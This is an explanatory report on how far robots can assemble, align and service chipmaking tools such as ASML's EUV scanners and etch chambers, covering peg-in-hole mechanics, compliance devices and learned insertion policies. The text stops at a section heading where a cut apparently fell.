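# Limits of robots in assembling, aligning and servicing chipmaking tools

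## The hand work in building and servicing chipmaking tools

A chipmaking tool is a machine that processes or measures silicon wafers, the thin discs from which manufacturers cut computer chips. A chip factory, or fab, runs hundreds of these tools in a cleanroom, where the air is filtered and everyone wears a hood and full-body suit to avoid shedding dust. Robots inside the tools and carriers on ceiling rails already move the wafers, so people in a modern fab seldom touch one. But skilled technicians assemble, adjust, clean and repair the tools largely by hand. How much of that work a robot could do depends on details such as how closely two parts fit and whether anything but a human arm can reach a bolt.

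### The main tools

Chips consist of patterned layers, and a fab builds each layer with roughly the same cycle of steps. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, and a lithography scanner projects a pattern onto it. After the resist is baked and developed, an etcher uses reactive gases to remove the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Other tools implant ions, strip the remaining resist or measure the result. According to the *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report, turning a wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

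The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of the most advanced lithography scanners, which print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A powerful laser produces this light by striking droplets of tin, and mirrors steer it to the wafer because glass lenses would absorb it. The newest EUV scanners, called High-NA, have a higher numerical aperture, a measure of how well the optics gather and focus light. Intel, the American chipmaker that bought the first one, expects them to print features up to 1.7 times smaller than earlier EUV scanners.

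Etchers and deposition tools are built around a process chamber, a sealed vessel in which gases, often in the form of plasma (electrically charged gas), act on the wafer. Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are among the main makers. In its yearly filing with US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2025), Lam Research describes processes that add only a few layers of atoms at a time, and warns that one dust particle in a chip's copper wiring can slow the device or ruin it.

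### How people build a scanner

An EUV scanner is built from modules, self-contained units such as the stage that carries the wafer or the handler that loads the reticle (the plate that holds the chip pattern). Suppliers make most of the parts and modules, about 80% of the bill of materials according to ASML. In ASML's cleanrooms in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, module builders assemble, adjust and align fine mechanical parts, then check the finished module on a dedicated test machine. In a 2026 job listing, *EF Module Build Assembler*, ASML says it would ideally like applicants to have four years of precision assembly experience and two years at ASML, though it will consider keen people with less.

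A system-build team then installs the modules in the scanner, aligns them with one another and tests the assembled machine against its specifications. The team handles both large and delicate parts, and ASML prefers applicants who have worked with "both coarse and fine mechanics", according to its *NXE System Build Scanner Assembler* listing. It also expects them to find the cause when something is out of specification and to train colleagues.

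Applicants for the general entry-level post in ASML's *Assembler Technician* listing need no background in semiconductors. They need a vocational qualification in a technical field, such as automotive technology, and at least two years of hands-on work with machines or technical equipment. They must be able to read technical drawings and should have some experience of measurement or fault-finding. ASML teaches the rest through coaching and detailed work instructions, and pays a fixed €47,500 to €53,500 a year before shift allowance and profit share.

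Newcomers arrive with general dexterity and a knack for diagnosing machines, and learn the product on the job. An engineer can load a written procedure into a robot's computer in moments, but it is harder to give the robot the general dexterity that ASML takes for granted in a car mechanic.

ASML has traditionally tested each scanner, partially dismantled it for shipment and rebuilt it in the customer's fab, so people do some of the assembly twice. DHL's *Focus on the details*, an older account by the logistics company, describes this process, in which different technicians do the rebuilding and the largest machines fill 20 trucks. To shorten the sequence, ASML skips some factory tests on certain machines and leaves final testing until they are at the customer's site. In 2022, eeNews Europe's *ASML sees fast shipments of chip equipment hit results* covered this practice, which ASML calls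 fast shipment. The customer gets the machine sooner, but ASML waits longer to book the revenue.

### Installing the first High-NA scanner

The delivery of Intel's first High-NA machine suggests how much labour an installation can take. *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024) says the first modules shipped in December 2023. The scanner travelled to Hillsboro, Oregon, in more than 250 crates inside 43 freight containers, which were flown overseas on several cargo planes and then carried on 20 trucks. Intel says the scanner weighs more than 150 tonnes.

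During the work, Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* forecast that 250 engineers from ASML and Intel would need about six months to install the machine, and that calibration would take further weeks or months. Assembly took less time than forecast. Intel announced on 18 April 2024 that it was complete, just under five months after delivery according to All About Industries' *State-of-the-art CMOS process technology High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months*.

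If all 250 people had worked full time for those five months, the installation would have taken about 100 person-years. The true figure is probably well below this upper limit, since specialists on a job like this come and go. The estimate is also for a first attempt, and Intel's second High-NA scanner took less time to assemble, according to TrendForce's *Intel Completes Assembly of Second High-NA EUV System, ASML Confirms* (2024).

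TrendForce also reported an announcement by ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, that the company can assemble High-NA machines directly at the customer's site. He said this saves both sides time and money because the machines don't have to be assembled, dismantled and reassembled. The change reduces the total amount of hand work, but it also moves some of what remains from ASML's factories to fabs on several continents, where it is probably harder to automate. In a factory, engineers can bolt a robot to the floor, build fixtures around it and have it repeat one task for years, but a given fab may install a High-NA scanner only a handful of times.

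Other customers have followed, including the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, which finished assembling a later model, the EXE:5200B, in its own fab by September 2025. Van Gerven (2025), in *SK Hynix installs high-NA EUV production tool*, calls it the first High-NA production machine assembled outside ASML's premises.

Before an assembled tool is ready for use, the customer runs acceptance tests to check, under fab-like conditions, that it does what the contract promises. For the EXE:5200B, a High-NA EUV scanner, this meant 175 wafers an hour and an overlay accuracy (how well one printed layer lines up with the layer below) of 0.7 nanometres. Van Gerven reports in *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (2025) that Intel completed those tests in December 2025. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*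 (2026) reports that by July 2026 Intel was using High-NA scanners for some layers of a processor in volume production.

### Keeping tools running

Servicing a chipmaking tool goes on for far longer than building it. ASML reports that about 95% of the systems it sold over the past 30 years are still in use, including nearly all the machines in its PAS 5500 line from the early 1990s. ASML has had to redesign some of that line's electronics, and it lists the retirement of engineers who know the machines as one of its difficulties. A service technician, or a robot that took over the job, would therefore have to work on designs from several decades.

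Fabs run day and night, and ASML estimates on its *Customer support* page that a stopped scanner can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute. Service engineers diagnose faults, replace parts, install upgrades and move machines between sites. ASML stores spare parts near its customers and meets more than 99% of requests for them within 24 hours. It also trains its own and its customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain the machines, and some of this training is hands-on.

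Much of this work is preventive maintenance (PM), which means inspecting, cleaning and calibrating a tool and replacing its parts on a schedule, before it fails. Etchers and deposition tools need a lot of PM because the chemistry that coats or erodes the wafer also coats and erodes the inside of the chamber.

### Four jobs

Nearly all the hand work in these stages is assembly, optical alignment, chamber cleaning or part replacement. These tasks overlap, but they make different demands on a robot.

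Assembly means joining parts and modules into a working machine, whether at a supplier, in ASML's factory or in the customer's fab. A typical example is the work of a module builder at Veldhoven, who lines up a part with its seat, feels whether it has gone in fully and straight, fastens it, connects it, and measures whether its position matches the drawing. Many of these steps are ordinary mechanical work done to an unusually tight standard.

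In optical alignment, a person adjusts a mirror, lens or sensor while measuring the effect on the light. A technician might turn a fine screw behind a mirror, read the change on an instrument, turn the screw back a little, then lock the mirror in place and measure again, because locking can shift it. According to Intel, the optics, sensors and stages in ASML's High-NA laboratory went through coarse calibration before the scanner printed its first lines 10 nanometres wide. Software does much of this kind of calibration, but people do the work by hand when a component has to be mounted, moved or fixed. The word "align" in ASML's assembly job listings also covers a lot of mechanical positioning, so the listings cannot be used to count the people who work on optics.

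Chamber cleaning removes the residue that builds up in an etch or deposition tool before it flakes off onto wafers. The tool can do some of this cleaning itself by running a reactive gas through the closed chamber between batches of wafers. Lam Research advertises its SPEED family of deposition tools partly on the large batches they can process between cleans. Eventually, though, someone has to open the chamber. In a typical manual clean of a deposition chamber, technicians let the chamber cool, fill it with clean gas to atmospheric pressure and lift the lid. They take out the removable parts, wipe the walls with lint-free cloths, and fit clean parts and fresh seals. Then they close the chamber, pump it down, check it for leaks and run test wafers until the results settle. A few fabs already use robots for parts of this kind of maintenance.

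Part replacement means exchanging a worn, faulty or outdated component in an existing machine. According to ASML's *EUV Service center Assembler* listing, staff replace critical parts of the scanner and its light source inside the EUV factory so that a fault does not hold up production. They remove the old hardware, install the new hardware, adjust it to specification and, for the light source, run calibration and qualification tests before handing it over. ASML wants at least three years of hands-on experience in fine mechanics for this job, but only two years for the general assembly job, with no fine mechanics specified. One plausible reason is that replacement takes place in a finished machine, where the technician must reach past expensive working parts without disturbing them.

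### How many people do it

Over 7,000 people work in ASML's seven cleanroom factories, according to its *Manufacturing* page. Its annual report for 2025 lists eight factories, along with around 10,000 customer-support employees and a total staff of more than 44,000. On those figures, manufacturing and customer support together make up somewhat under two-fifths of the staff.

That share overstates the hand work at ASML in one respect, because customer support includes applications specialists, who tune the machines' performance and may rarely pick up a tool. It is far too low as a measure of all the labour of building and servicing a scanner, because it leaves out the customers' own maintenance staff and the people at some 5,100 suppliers who build most of the modules.

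In early 2026, ASML announced about 1,700 job cuts, mainly to leadership roles in its technology and IT organisations, but expected manufacturing and customer support to keep growing, according to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026). ASML therefore wants more of this labour, but its hiring plans don't establish whether a labour shortage limits how many tools the industry can make.

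For etchers and deposition tools, the number of chambers is a better guide to the amount of service work than any one company's payroll. Applied Materials has connected more than 30,000 etch chambers to its monitoring software, according to Futurum Group's *Applied Materials Q1 FY 2026*. Each needs periodic cleaning and new parts, and the figure covers only one type of tool from one manufacturer.

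Robots are easiest to justify where one motion recurs thousands of times, and chamber maintenance comes much closer to that than scanner assembly does. ASML sold 535 systems in 2025, spread over several product families, while a large car plant builds that many cars in a day.

### What the robots consist of

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by joints, usually six or seven, with a motor at each. Sensors measure the angle of every joint, and a computer uses those angles to calculate where the end of the arm should be. The arm ends in a gripper, such as two flat fingers, a suction cup or a jointed hand.

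A force sensor, often mounted at the wrist between arm and gripper, measures how hard the robot is pushing, pulling and twisting. It reports three forces and three torques, which engineers together call a wrench. A camera may show a pin directly over its hole when the pin is resting on the rim. The robot can detect the difference from the wrench, much as a person would feel it.

Older industrial robots repeat motions that a programmer wrote out in advance. In robot learning, a policy is a program that turns the latest sensor readings into the next motion, many times a second. Engineers train it on recorded examples, by trial and error, or both. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, watching through its cameras and moving a joystick or a second arm that the robot copies. Teleoperation lets people work where they cannot or should not go, and it is also a common way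 to record examples for training a policy.

A cobot, or collaborative robot, is an arm made to work beside people without a safety cage, typically with limits on its speed and force. One ASML team has been considering cobots for making actuators, the devices that produce precise movements inside a scanner. In ASML's *Mechanical Engineering* internship listing, the team sought a bachelor's or master's student to start by September 2026 and stay for at least six months. The student would design and build a cobot application, measure its precision and repeatability (how closely the arm returns to the same point on the same command), judge whether accuracy, cycle time and risks made it feasible, and finally draw up a roadmap towards industrial use. In 2026, this team still didn't know whether cobots were feasible for making actuators. The listing doesn't cover what other groups at ASML may have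 running.

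## How a robot fits parts tighter than its own positioning error

The ASML team that was considering cobots for making actuators wanted its student to measure the arm's precision and repeatability. Those figures alone aren't enough to determine whether the arm could push a given pin into a given hole, because the parts guide each other once they touch. This is how technicians and machines routinely make fits much tighter than their positioning error.

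### Resolution, repeatability, accuracy and clearance

Resolution is the smallest change that a robot can command or a sensor can register. Repeatability is how closely an arm returns to the same point, and accuracy is how close it comes to a point it has not been taught, such as a coordinate from a drawing or a camera. Clearance is the gap between the parts, measured here as the difference between the diameters of the hole and the peg.

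A good figure for one of these measures is weak evidence about the others. An arm's joint sensors may register gripper movements of 0.001 mm while play in the gears lets the gripper move by 0.05 mm. If one link is half a millimetre longer than the control software assumes, the arm can miss by roughly that much every time, even if its repeatability is excellent. A one-metre aluminium link also grows by about 0.023 mm for each degree Celsius it warms, so the gripper can drift over a work shift while every joint reading stays the same.

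Factories have long avoided the accuracy problem by teaching the robot each position. Nevins, De Fazio and colleagues (1981) describe how this worked on the Cincinnati Milacron T3, a large hydraulic arm, in *Phase 1 Study to Define an Approach for Developing a Computer-Based System*, a report for NASA on repairing spacecraft by robot. An operator moved the arm into place and pressed a button to record its joint positions. When an arm returns to recorded positions, errors in the model of its own dimensions cancel out, and only repeatability matters. This works as long as the part is always in the same place. A mobile robot that rolls up to an etcher and finds a bolt by camera has to rely on accuracy, which is usually several times worse than repeatability.

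### An error budget

Suppose a robot has to put a 10 mm pin into a hole that is 0.02 mm wider. Its camera locates the hole with an error of 0.10 mm, the arm adds another 0.10 mm, and the pin sits 0.05 mm away from where the software assumes it is in the gripper. If these errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.15 mm

If the errors all pointed the same way, they would add up to 0.25 mm. A perfectly centred pin has only 0.01 mm of room on each side, so the typical error of 0.15 mm is 15 times too large. If 0.15 mm is the standard deviation in each horizontal direction, a robot that pushed straight down would get the pin into the hole about once in 450 attempts. A perfect camera would barely help, since the arm and the grasp alone contribute 0.11 mm. To succeed 99% of the time by position alone, the robot would need to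 cut its total error to about 0.003 mm.

In precise assembly, the clearance between parts is generally smaller than the uncertainty in sensing and controlling position, so position control alone isn't enough, according to *Fast Skill Learning for Variable Compliance Robotic Assembly* (2019). Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reach to Insert*, add that errors accumulate when a robot has to pick up the peg itself, whereas many experiments start with the peg already firmly held and lined up. Cameras are also much less useful during insertion. Nevins and colleagues point out that a robot can't look into a hole while putting something in it, and that measuring tilt by camera to better than a degree is hard.

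In *Rigid Part Mating*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Whitney (2004) therefore recommends planning large movements carefully to prevent errors. Errors should be expected in the last small movements, so Whitney recommends arranging the geometry, friction and springiness to let the parts go together anyway.

### What happens when a peg enters a hole

Engineers study this problem with a cylindrical peg and a matching hole, which represent dowels, shafts, bearings and many connectors. This simple model covers much of real assembly work. Nevins and colleagues tallied the assembly steps in products such as bicycle brakes, electric jigsaws and car alternators, and found that simple insertion and driving screws were the most common.

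Most holes have a chamfer, a sloping rim that widens the mouth. In our example, a chamfer 0.5 mm wide would catch the pin more than 99% of the time, despite the 0.15 mm error. As the robot presses down, the slope pushes the pin sideways towards the hole. On a frictionless 45-degree chamfer, the sideways force equals the upward force. Friction makes the sideways force the smaller of the two. Nevins and colleagues put the friction coefficient μ (the ratio of friction to the force pressing two surfaces together) at about 0.2 for steel parts and 1.0 for aluminium ones. The sideways force is two-thirds of the upward force at 0.2 and zero at 1.0, where the pin sits on the slope without sliding.

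The shape of the chamfer also affects how much energy it takes to insert a part. Hennessey (1982), in *Compliant Part Mating and Minimum Energy Chamfer Design*, cut three aluminium chamfers, one with a calculated best slope and two with slopes on either side of it. Insertion with the other two took 18% and 29% more energy than with the best slope. These increases are modest, so an existing chamfer of ordinary shape is probably good enough for a robot.

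Once the tip passes the chamfer, the peg usually touches one side of the hole and slides down it, which is called one-point contact. If the peg is tilted, its opposite side soon meets the other wall, and two-point contact begins. The walls now have to turn the peg upright, so the insertion force rises at first, then falls as the contacts move further apart and gain leverage. In a successful insertion, one contact breaks, the peg straightens until it lies along the wall, and it slides to the bottom.

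A robot can detect that a peg has reached the bottom of its hole from a sudden rise in the force opposing its push. *Towards Generalized Robot Assembly through Compliance-Enabled Contact Formations* (2023) uses this signal, but a similar rise occurs if the robot's fingertips hit the rim, and a stuck peg would also produce one. The robot therefore needs an independent check of depth, which in a chipmaking tool might mean measuring the height of the seated part to a few hundredths of a millimetre.

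### Jamming and wedging

A peg can stick in two ways during two-point contact, and each has a different remedy. One is jamming, where the robot pushes in the wrong direction. A sideways force Fx presses the peg against the wall and creates friction of up to μFx, so the peg moves only if the downward force Fz is larger than that. The ratio Fx/Fz must stay below 1/μ, and any twisting moment lowers that limit. As the peg goes deeper, the walls resist twisting better and a wider range of pushes will work. Lim (2022), in *On disengaging a peg from a hole*, notes that changing the direction of the force easily frees a jammed peg.

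Wedging is worse, because the parts grip each other and pushing harder does not help. Its limit follows from simple geometry. Take a peg of diameter d in a hole of diameter D, tilted by a small angle θ in radians. Over a depth l, the tilt shifts the peg sideways by about lθ. The peg touches both walls when that shift uses up the gap D − d. Whitney expresses clearance as a fraction of the hole's diameter, c = (D − d)/D, so two-point contact begins when

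l/D = c/θ

Each wall pushes on the peg at right angles to its surface, but friction allows the push to lean by an angle of up to arctan μ. The two contacts are about D apart across the hole and l apart along it. If l/D is less than μ, the leaning forces can point straight at each other and squeeze the peg between them. They balance without any help from the robot, and the peg is stuck. Wedging is therefore impossible if two-point contact starts deeper than μD, which requires c/θ to be greater than μ, or

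θ < c/μ

For the 10 mm pin, c is 0.002. If μ is 0.1, the tilt must stay below 0.02 radians, or 1.1 degrees. A pin tilted by exactly that much would touch both walls at a depth of 1 mm. The limit halves for dry steel, with μ at 0.2, and falls to about a tenth of a degree for aluminium, with μ at 1.0. Few robots could guarantee a tenth of a degree from a camera image. The angle in the formula is the tilt when two-point contact starts, which can differ from the tilt at which the robot first presented the pin because contact with the chamfer and wall may turn the pin on the way in.

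Large parts are more demanding than the 0.02 mm figure suggests. Multiplying the limit by the part's width gives the tolerable height difference from one edge to the other, which equals the clearance divided by μ, whatever the width. A 300 mm ring with 0.05 mm of clearance and μ of 0.2 has to stay level to within 0.25 mm across its diameter. It can also wedge until it is 60 mm deep, so if its seat is only 20 mm deep, it can wedge at any point on the way in, much as a wide, shallow drawer can stick.

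According to Lim, wedging begins when the peg reaches two-point contact and a force slightly bends or compresses the parts, increasing the tilt. When the force relaxes, the parts spring back, and the contact forces line up and hold the peg. Lim confirmed this by splitting a hole in two and measuring the forces on each half. A low force limit is therefore a simple way to help prevent wedging, since the robot has to deform the parts before they can lock.

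Parts can also jam or wedge when a robot pulls them out during servicing. Goli (2024), in *Jamming problems and the effects of compliance in dual peg hole disassembly*, warns that unbalanced forces can cause this and can damage both the parts and the robot. People free a stuck part by shaking, twisting or knocking it. In Lim's simulations, a pulsating pull sometimes freed the peg with less total impulse (force multiplied by time) than a steady one, but the steady pull did better at the lowest forces.

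### The remote centre compliance

In the 1970s, engineers at the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts developed a purely mechanical way to insert a peg without these failures. Their device, the remote centre compliance (RCC), is a springy unit between the robot's wrist and its gripper. Its patent, *Remote center compliance system* (Watson, 1978), describes two sets of flexible rods. One set runs parallel to the peg and lets it shift sideways. The other set points towards a spot at or near the peg's tip and lets the peg rotate about that spot.

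The arrangement corrects sideways error and tilt separately. A sideways push from the chamfer moves the peg across without tilting it. When the tip then touches both walls, the twisting moment turns the peg upright without moving the tip off the hole. An ordinary springy wrist pivots far above the tip, so a push at the tip swings the peg and adds tilt when the robot needs to remove it.

Whitney's fuller condition for avoiding wedging shows how much the position of the pivot matters. If the peg starts with a tilt θ₀ and a sideways error ε₀, the quantity θ₀ + Sε₀ must lie between −c/μ and +c/μ, where

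S = L/(L² + Kθ/Kx)

Here L is the distance from the tip to the effective pivot, Kθ is the support's stiffness against rotation and Kx is its stiffness against sideways movement. When L is zero, S is zero, so the sideways error has no effect and only the initial tilt matters. With a pivot 100 mm above the tip and very little resistance to rotation, each millimetre of sideways error adds about 0.01 radians, half the allowance for our pin. Whitney's original 1982 paper checked models of insertion force against experimental data.

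Nevins and colleagues at Draper reported that RCCs succeeded every time within their working range, and that normal industrial use required corrections of about 2.5 mm sideways and one degree of tilt. They were describing their own laboratory's invention, but its adoption by industry supports their report. Hennessey wrote in 1982 that industrial automation already used the device extensively. Suppliers still sell RCCs, and Plantautomation Technology's *RCC Remote Center Compensators* describes versions with rubbery pads instead of rods.

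An RCC needs no sensors, power or software, and it works without the exact clearance being known. But its designer must know the length of the peg, because the pivot has to sit near the tip. Hennessey found that a pivot too close to the end can produce a different, unwanted kind of contact. The robot must also bring the peg to within the width of the chamfer and roughly in line with the hole.

A compliant wrist also lets a part sag under its own weight. If the wrist has a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, a 2 kg part held sideways sags by about 2 mm before it touches anything. Lim adds that available RCCs withstand high forces only in compression, which is a problem for a robot that must also pull old parts out of a chipmaking tool, and analyses a design that would withstand them in both compression and tension.

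### Force control and search

Software can make a robot arm behave like a spring whose stiffness engineers can change for each part. In impedance control, the arm responds to contact as though a spring and a damper connected it to its commanded position. If a pin is 0.15 mm off to one side, an arm with a stiffness of 500 newtons per millimetre would press on the wall of the hole with 75 newtons, while one set to 0.5 newtons per millimetre would press with 0.075 newtons. Admittance control achieves a similar effect by measuring the force and calculating how far the arm should move in response.

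Hybrid force-position control lets a robot control position in some directions and force in others. For example, the robot might follow a planned path downwards while holding the sideways forces at zero. *Towards Generalized Robot Assembly through Compliance-Enabled Contact Formations* describes an insertion in which the robot maintains a downward force of 1.5 newtons and minimises the sideways forces to avoid jamming and help the object centre itself.

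The arm's response to a contact force has to reduce the error however the parts are misaligned. *Admittance Matrix Design for Force Guided Assembly* sets out to design such a response. This is possible only if the force at each misalignment carries enough information to determine a corrective motion, and for some parts it doesn't. Friction makes the problem harder because it can mask the direction of the error. If the control is too stiff, it may become unstable and chatter against the part. If it is too soft, the force signals become small and the peg's position uncertain.

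Whitney also doubted that a whole arm could react fast enough. At an approach speed of 250 mm per second, correcting an error of 1.3 mm requires adjustments at about 50 cycles per second, which he considered beyond any arm with a useful reach. This objection matters much less for scanners than for car parts, because a factory that spends months on each machine can take extra seconds to fit a part. The required rate falls in proportion to the approach speed, so at 2.5 mm per second the arm would need only half a cycle per second.

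If there is no chamfer, or the starting error is larger than the chamfer can absorb, the robot has to search for the hole. It can press the peg lightly against the surface and trace a widening spiral until the peg drops in. For our pin and a hole with no chamfer, the turns of the spiral could be no more than 0.02 mm apart. Covering a circle of 0.45 mm radius, three times the typical error, would take about 32 mm of travel, or half a minute at 1 mm per second. This is slow but tolerable on a steel plate. On a coated or sealing surface, the scraping might do more harm than the delay.

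Other searches make better use of contact. *Vision-driven Compliant Manipulation for Reliable, High-Precision Assembly Tasks* (2021) starts with the peg tilted, so that it touches the hole early and the contact helps line it up before the robot turns it upright. *Extremum Seeking Controlled Wiggling for Tactile Insertion* (2024) describes wiggling the object, much as a person would with a key in a stiff lock, and using the strain in the grip as a guide.

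In *Accurate Pose Estimation Using Contact Manifold Sampling for Safe Peg-in-Hole Insertion of Complex Geometries* (2025), the robot works out the hole's position and orientation by touch. It then backs off slightly to avoid jamming, lines up the peg while keeping its depth constant, and pushes it in with a softer response. The pegs had five irregular shapes based on industrial joints, but they were 3D-printed, with rounded edges and clearances of 0.1 to 1.0 mm. These fits are at least five times looser than the one in our example, so the experiment tests difficult shapes more than tight fits.

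These methods need more information about the part than an RCC does. For force control, an engineer normally has to supply the direction of the hole, a safe force limit and a stiffness that suits the materials. A spiral search also needs the height of the surface, the likely size of the error and the clearance, which sets the spacing of the turns. *Facet-0* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026) notes that moving classical controllers to a new workpiece often means identifying the directions and tuning the parameters again. Learned policies may reduce this preparation, though the one Meng and colleagues trained succeeded in only 67% of attempts at a clearance of 0.05 mm.

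### Moving the precision into the fixture

Another approach is to build the precision into the parts or the fixture that holds them, so that the arm only has to bring them roughly together. The simplest example is a pair of long guide pins with tapered ends, which enter first and line up everything behind them, such as a dense electrical connector that would bend if it met its socket at an angle. Two pins 200 mm apart, each with 0.02 mm of clearance, limit rotation in the plane of the joint to about 0.0001 radians. Designers often pair a round hole with a slot so that a small error in the spacing doesn't make the pins bind.

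A kinematic coupling can locate a part even more precisely. In a common form, three balls under the part rest in three V-shaped grooves. Each ball touches its groove at two points, and the six contacts are exactly enough to stop the part from moving in three directions and rotating about three axes. The part therefore has only one resting position and settles there each time someone puts it back. A robot can be off by a millimetre or more when it lowers the part, as long as every ball lands in its groove.

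Ordinary kinematic couplings concentrate the load on very small areas. *Design of quasi-kinematic couplings* (Culpepper, 2004) describes a cheaper variant in which the balls touch rounded grooves along arcs. This constrains the part slightly more than necessary, but it can still give sub-micron precision (better than a thousandth of a millimetre) and let the joined surfaces seal. With either type, someone must still measure where the part sits relative to the rest of the machine, because a coupling can repeatedly return a part to the same wrong place. A speck of dirt in a groove would also shift the part.

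Where no surface can define the final position, the arm can bring the part close enough for a fine-motion stage to make the last adjustment. The stage is a small mechanism with a short range, often driven by crystals that expand slightly under a voltage. Whitney's scaling argument supports dividing the work this way. The torque needed to swing a mass in a given time grows with the square of the arm's length, and he estimated that moving his arm and hand took about 85 times as much torque as moving his hand alone.

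The springiness or fine motion can also go under the fixed part. Hennessey cites Arai and Kinoshita, who recommended a compliant worktable for small batches but agreed that for mass production the compliance is better placed in the support for the moving part. Scanner assembly is small-batch work, and a worktable can stay in the factory while the arm changes grippers. A worktable would be much less useful to a robot repairing a scanner in a customer's fab.

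### Are robots precise enough for toolmaking?

Robot arms are usually "not precise enough" in the sense that they can't place a part to within its clearance, but neither can people. In 1981, Nevins and colleagues listed an accuracy of about 0.5 mm for the PUMA, an electric arm with roughly human reach, and 5 mm for an astronaut in a spacesuit. A technician in cleanroom gloves can be far more accurate than the astronaut, but still relies on touch to find a hole with 0.01 mm of clearance on each side.

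Engineers solved the basic problem almost half a century ago for rigid parts with chamfers and accessible holes. Most of their experience came from ordinary industrial products, so it doesn't prove that a robot could assemble a scanner module. But the same mechanics apply to a dowel in a scanner as to a shaft in an alternator, so a positioning error of 0.15 mm is no reason to rule the robot out.

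The claim is stronger where contact can't guide the part. A mirror may have to stop at a position that only a measurement of light can identify, and a polished surface may not tolerate any contact. Wide rings and bare aluminium leave very little room for tilt, so a robot may need a levelling fixture as well as a good force sensor. In these cases, a suitable stage or fixture would probably help more than a better arm.

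The more general difficulty is preparing the robot for each fit. If a tool had a thousand different fits and an engineer needed two days to tune the robot for each, the work would take about nine person-years. ASML could perhaps justify that for a scanner it expects to build for a decade, but the tuning would be hard to justify for a joint that a service engineer opens twice a year.

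## What learned robot skills achieve in tight assembly

If a robot could learn to fit parts together from examples or practice, an engineer would not have to tune its directions, force limits and search pattern for every joint. Researchers have tested such learning on metal pegs, electrical connectors and computer parts, at clearances down to 0.02 mm, the same as in the earlier pin-and-hole example. The best learned policies now succeed in most attempts, but their usefulness in toolmaking would depend largely on how much help and practice they needed first.

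### Learning from demonstrations

In imitation learning, an operator remotely controls a robot to perform the task while a computer records the camera images, sensor readings and motions. Training then adjusts a policy until it produces similar motions in similar situations.

Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReTac-ACT*, taught a two-armed robot to pick up a round steel peg and put it in a hole. They demonstrated the task by steering the robot with virtual-reality controllers, and needed 50 to 100 demonstrations for each clearance between peg and hole. The robot had three cameras, and optical sensors in its fingertips that photograph how the contact surface deforms. The policy relies mostly on the cameras while the arm moves freely and gives more weight to touch after contact.

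At a clearance of 0.1 mm, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts. ACT and Diffusion Policy, two widely used imitation policies that rely on cameras alone, succeeded in 15% and 0%. Part of this gap came from failed grasps, since ACT failed to grasp the peg in 40% of attempts and Diffusion Policy in 70%. But even when ACT grasped the peg, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts.

Adding touch sensors is not enough by itself. When Ruan and colleagues mixed sight and touch in fixed proportions, success at an easy 3 mm clearance fell from 90% to 35%, about what ACT achieved without touch.

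A more general weakness of imitation is that good operators rarely demonstrate how to recover from a mistake. Meng and colleagues took a policy trained purely by imitation and tested it on pegs of five shapes. It succeeded in 76% of attempts at a clearance of 1.5 mm, 24% at 0.25 mm and none of 75 at 0.05 mm. At the tighter clearances, contact pushed the peg out of position in the gripper, and the policy had not learned what to do next.

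### Practising on the real robot

In reinforcement learning, the robot tries different motions, and training makes the ones that lead to a reward more likely. The robot learns to recover from mistakes because it makes them during training and sometimes corrects them. Training can also be slow and can wear or damage the parts.

Meng and colleagues used imitation learning to teach their robot to grasp the peg and bring it close to the hole, and reinforcement learning only for the insertion. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure, and took over with a hand controller when the robot had difficulty. The robot usually made its first unaided insertion within 30 minutes. That took 1,000 to 2,000 control steps, which at ten steps a second is only about two to three minutes of motion.

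The resulting policy is the one that succeeded in 50 of 75 attempts (67%) at 0.05 mm. It chooses motions from camera images. During training, a second program called a critic estimates how likely a motion is to end in success, and only the critic receives touch readings. When the critic had no touch readings, the robot succeeded in 39 of 75 attempts, and the force on the peg fluctuated by more than 50 newtons at worst, compared with 20 newtons for the full method. Touch readings in training therefore helped the robot learn gentler motions.

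### Practising in simulation

A simulated robot can jam a part thousands of times without damaging anything. But simulated friction and contact forces differ from real ones, so a policy may learn strategies that work only in the simulator.

*InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, dealt with this by varying the friction, the stiffness of the arm and the reported position of the hole from one simulated attempt to the next, and sometimes switching off the force signal altogether. The team also made the reward for going deeper larger when the peg was well lined up. With a more common reward based on distance from the final position, success stayed near zero because that reward encouraged the policy to push down too early.

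The team then ran the policies on a real arm without further training. At a clearance of 0.02 mm, the robot inserted round and hexagonal pegs in all 20 attempts each, a triangular peg in 17 of 20 and an L-shaped peg in 18 of 20. In total, it succeeded in 75 of 80 attempts, compared with 45 for policies that had no force readings.

More surprisingly, a policy also worked on parts it was not trained on. Ma and colleagues trained one policy only on a simulated hexagonal peg at 0.1 mm, then gave the real robot eight new tasks. These included inserting USB and power plugs, fitting three connectors from electric-car battery circuits, and meshing one gear with another. The robot succeeded in 152 of 160 attempts (95%).

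The robot started with the part already in its gripper, and a person had guided the arm by hand to record where the hole was. The robot did not rely heavily on that position being exact, since it still succeeded in 38 of 45 attempts when the team shifted it by up to 3 mm. A more serious restriction is that the gripper always pointed straight down, so the policy could correct sideways errors and twist but not tilt, which makes a wide ring wedge.

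Ma and colleagues also compared their method with spiral search and other standard methods in simulation. Across eight combinations of shape and clearance, the standard methods succeeded in 20% to 29% of attempts, while the learned policies with force readings succeeded in 92%. An engineer who tuned a spiral search to each fit would probably do much better than 29%, but a learned policy should make that tuning unnecessary.

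### Facet-0

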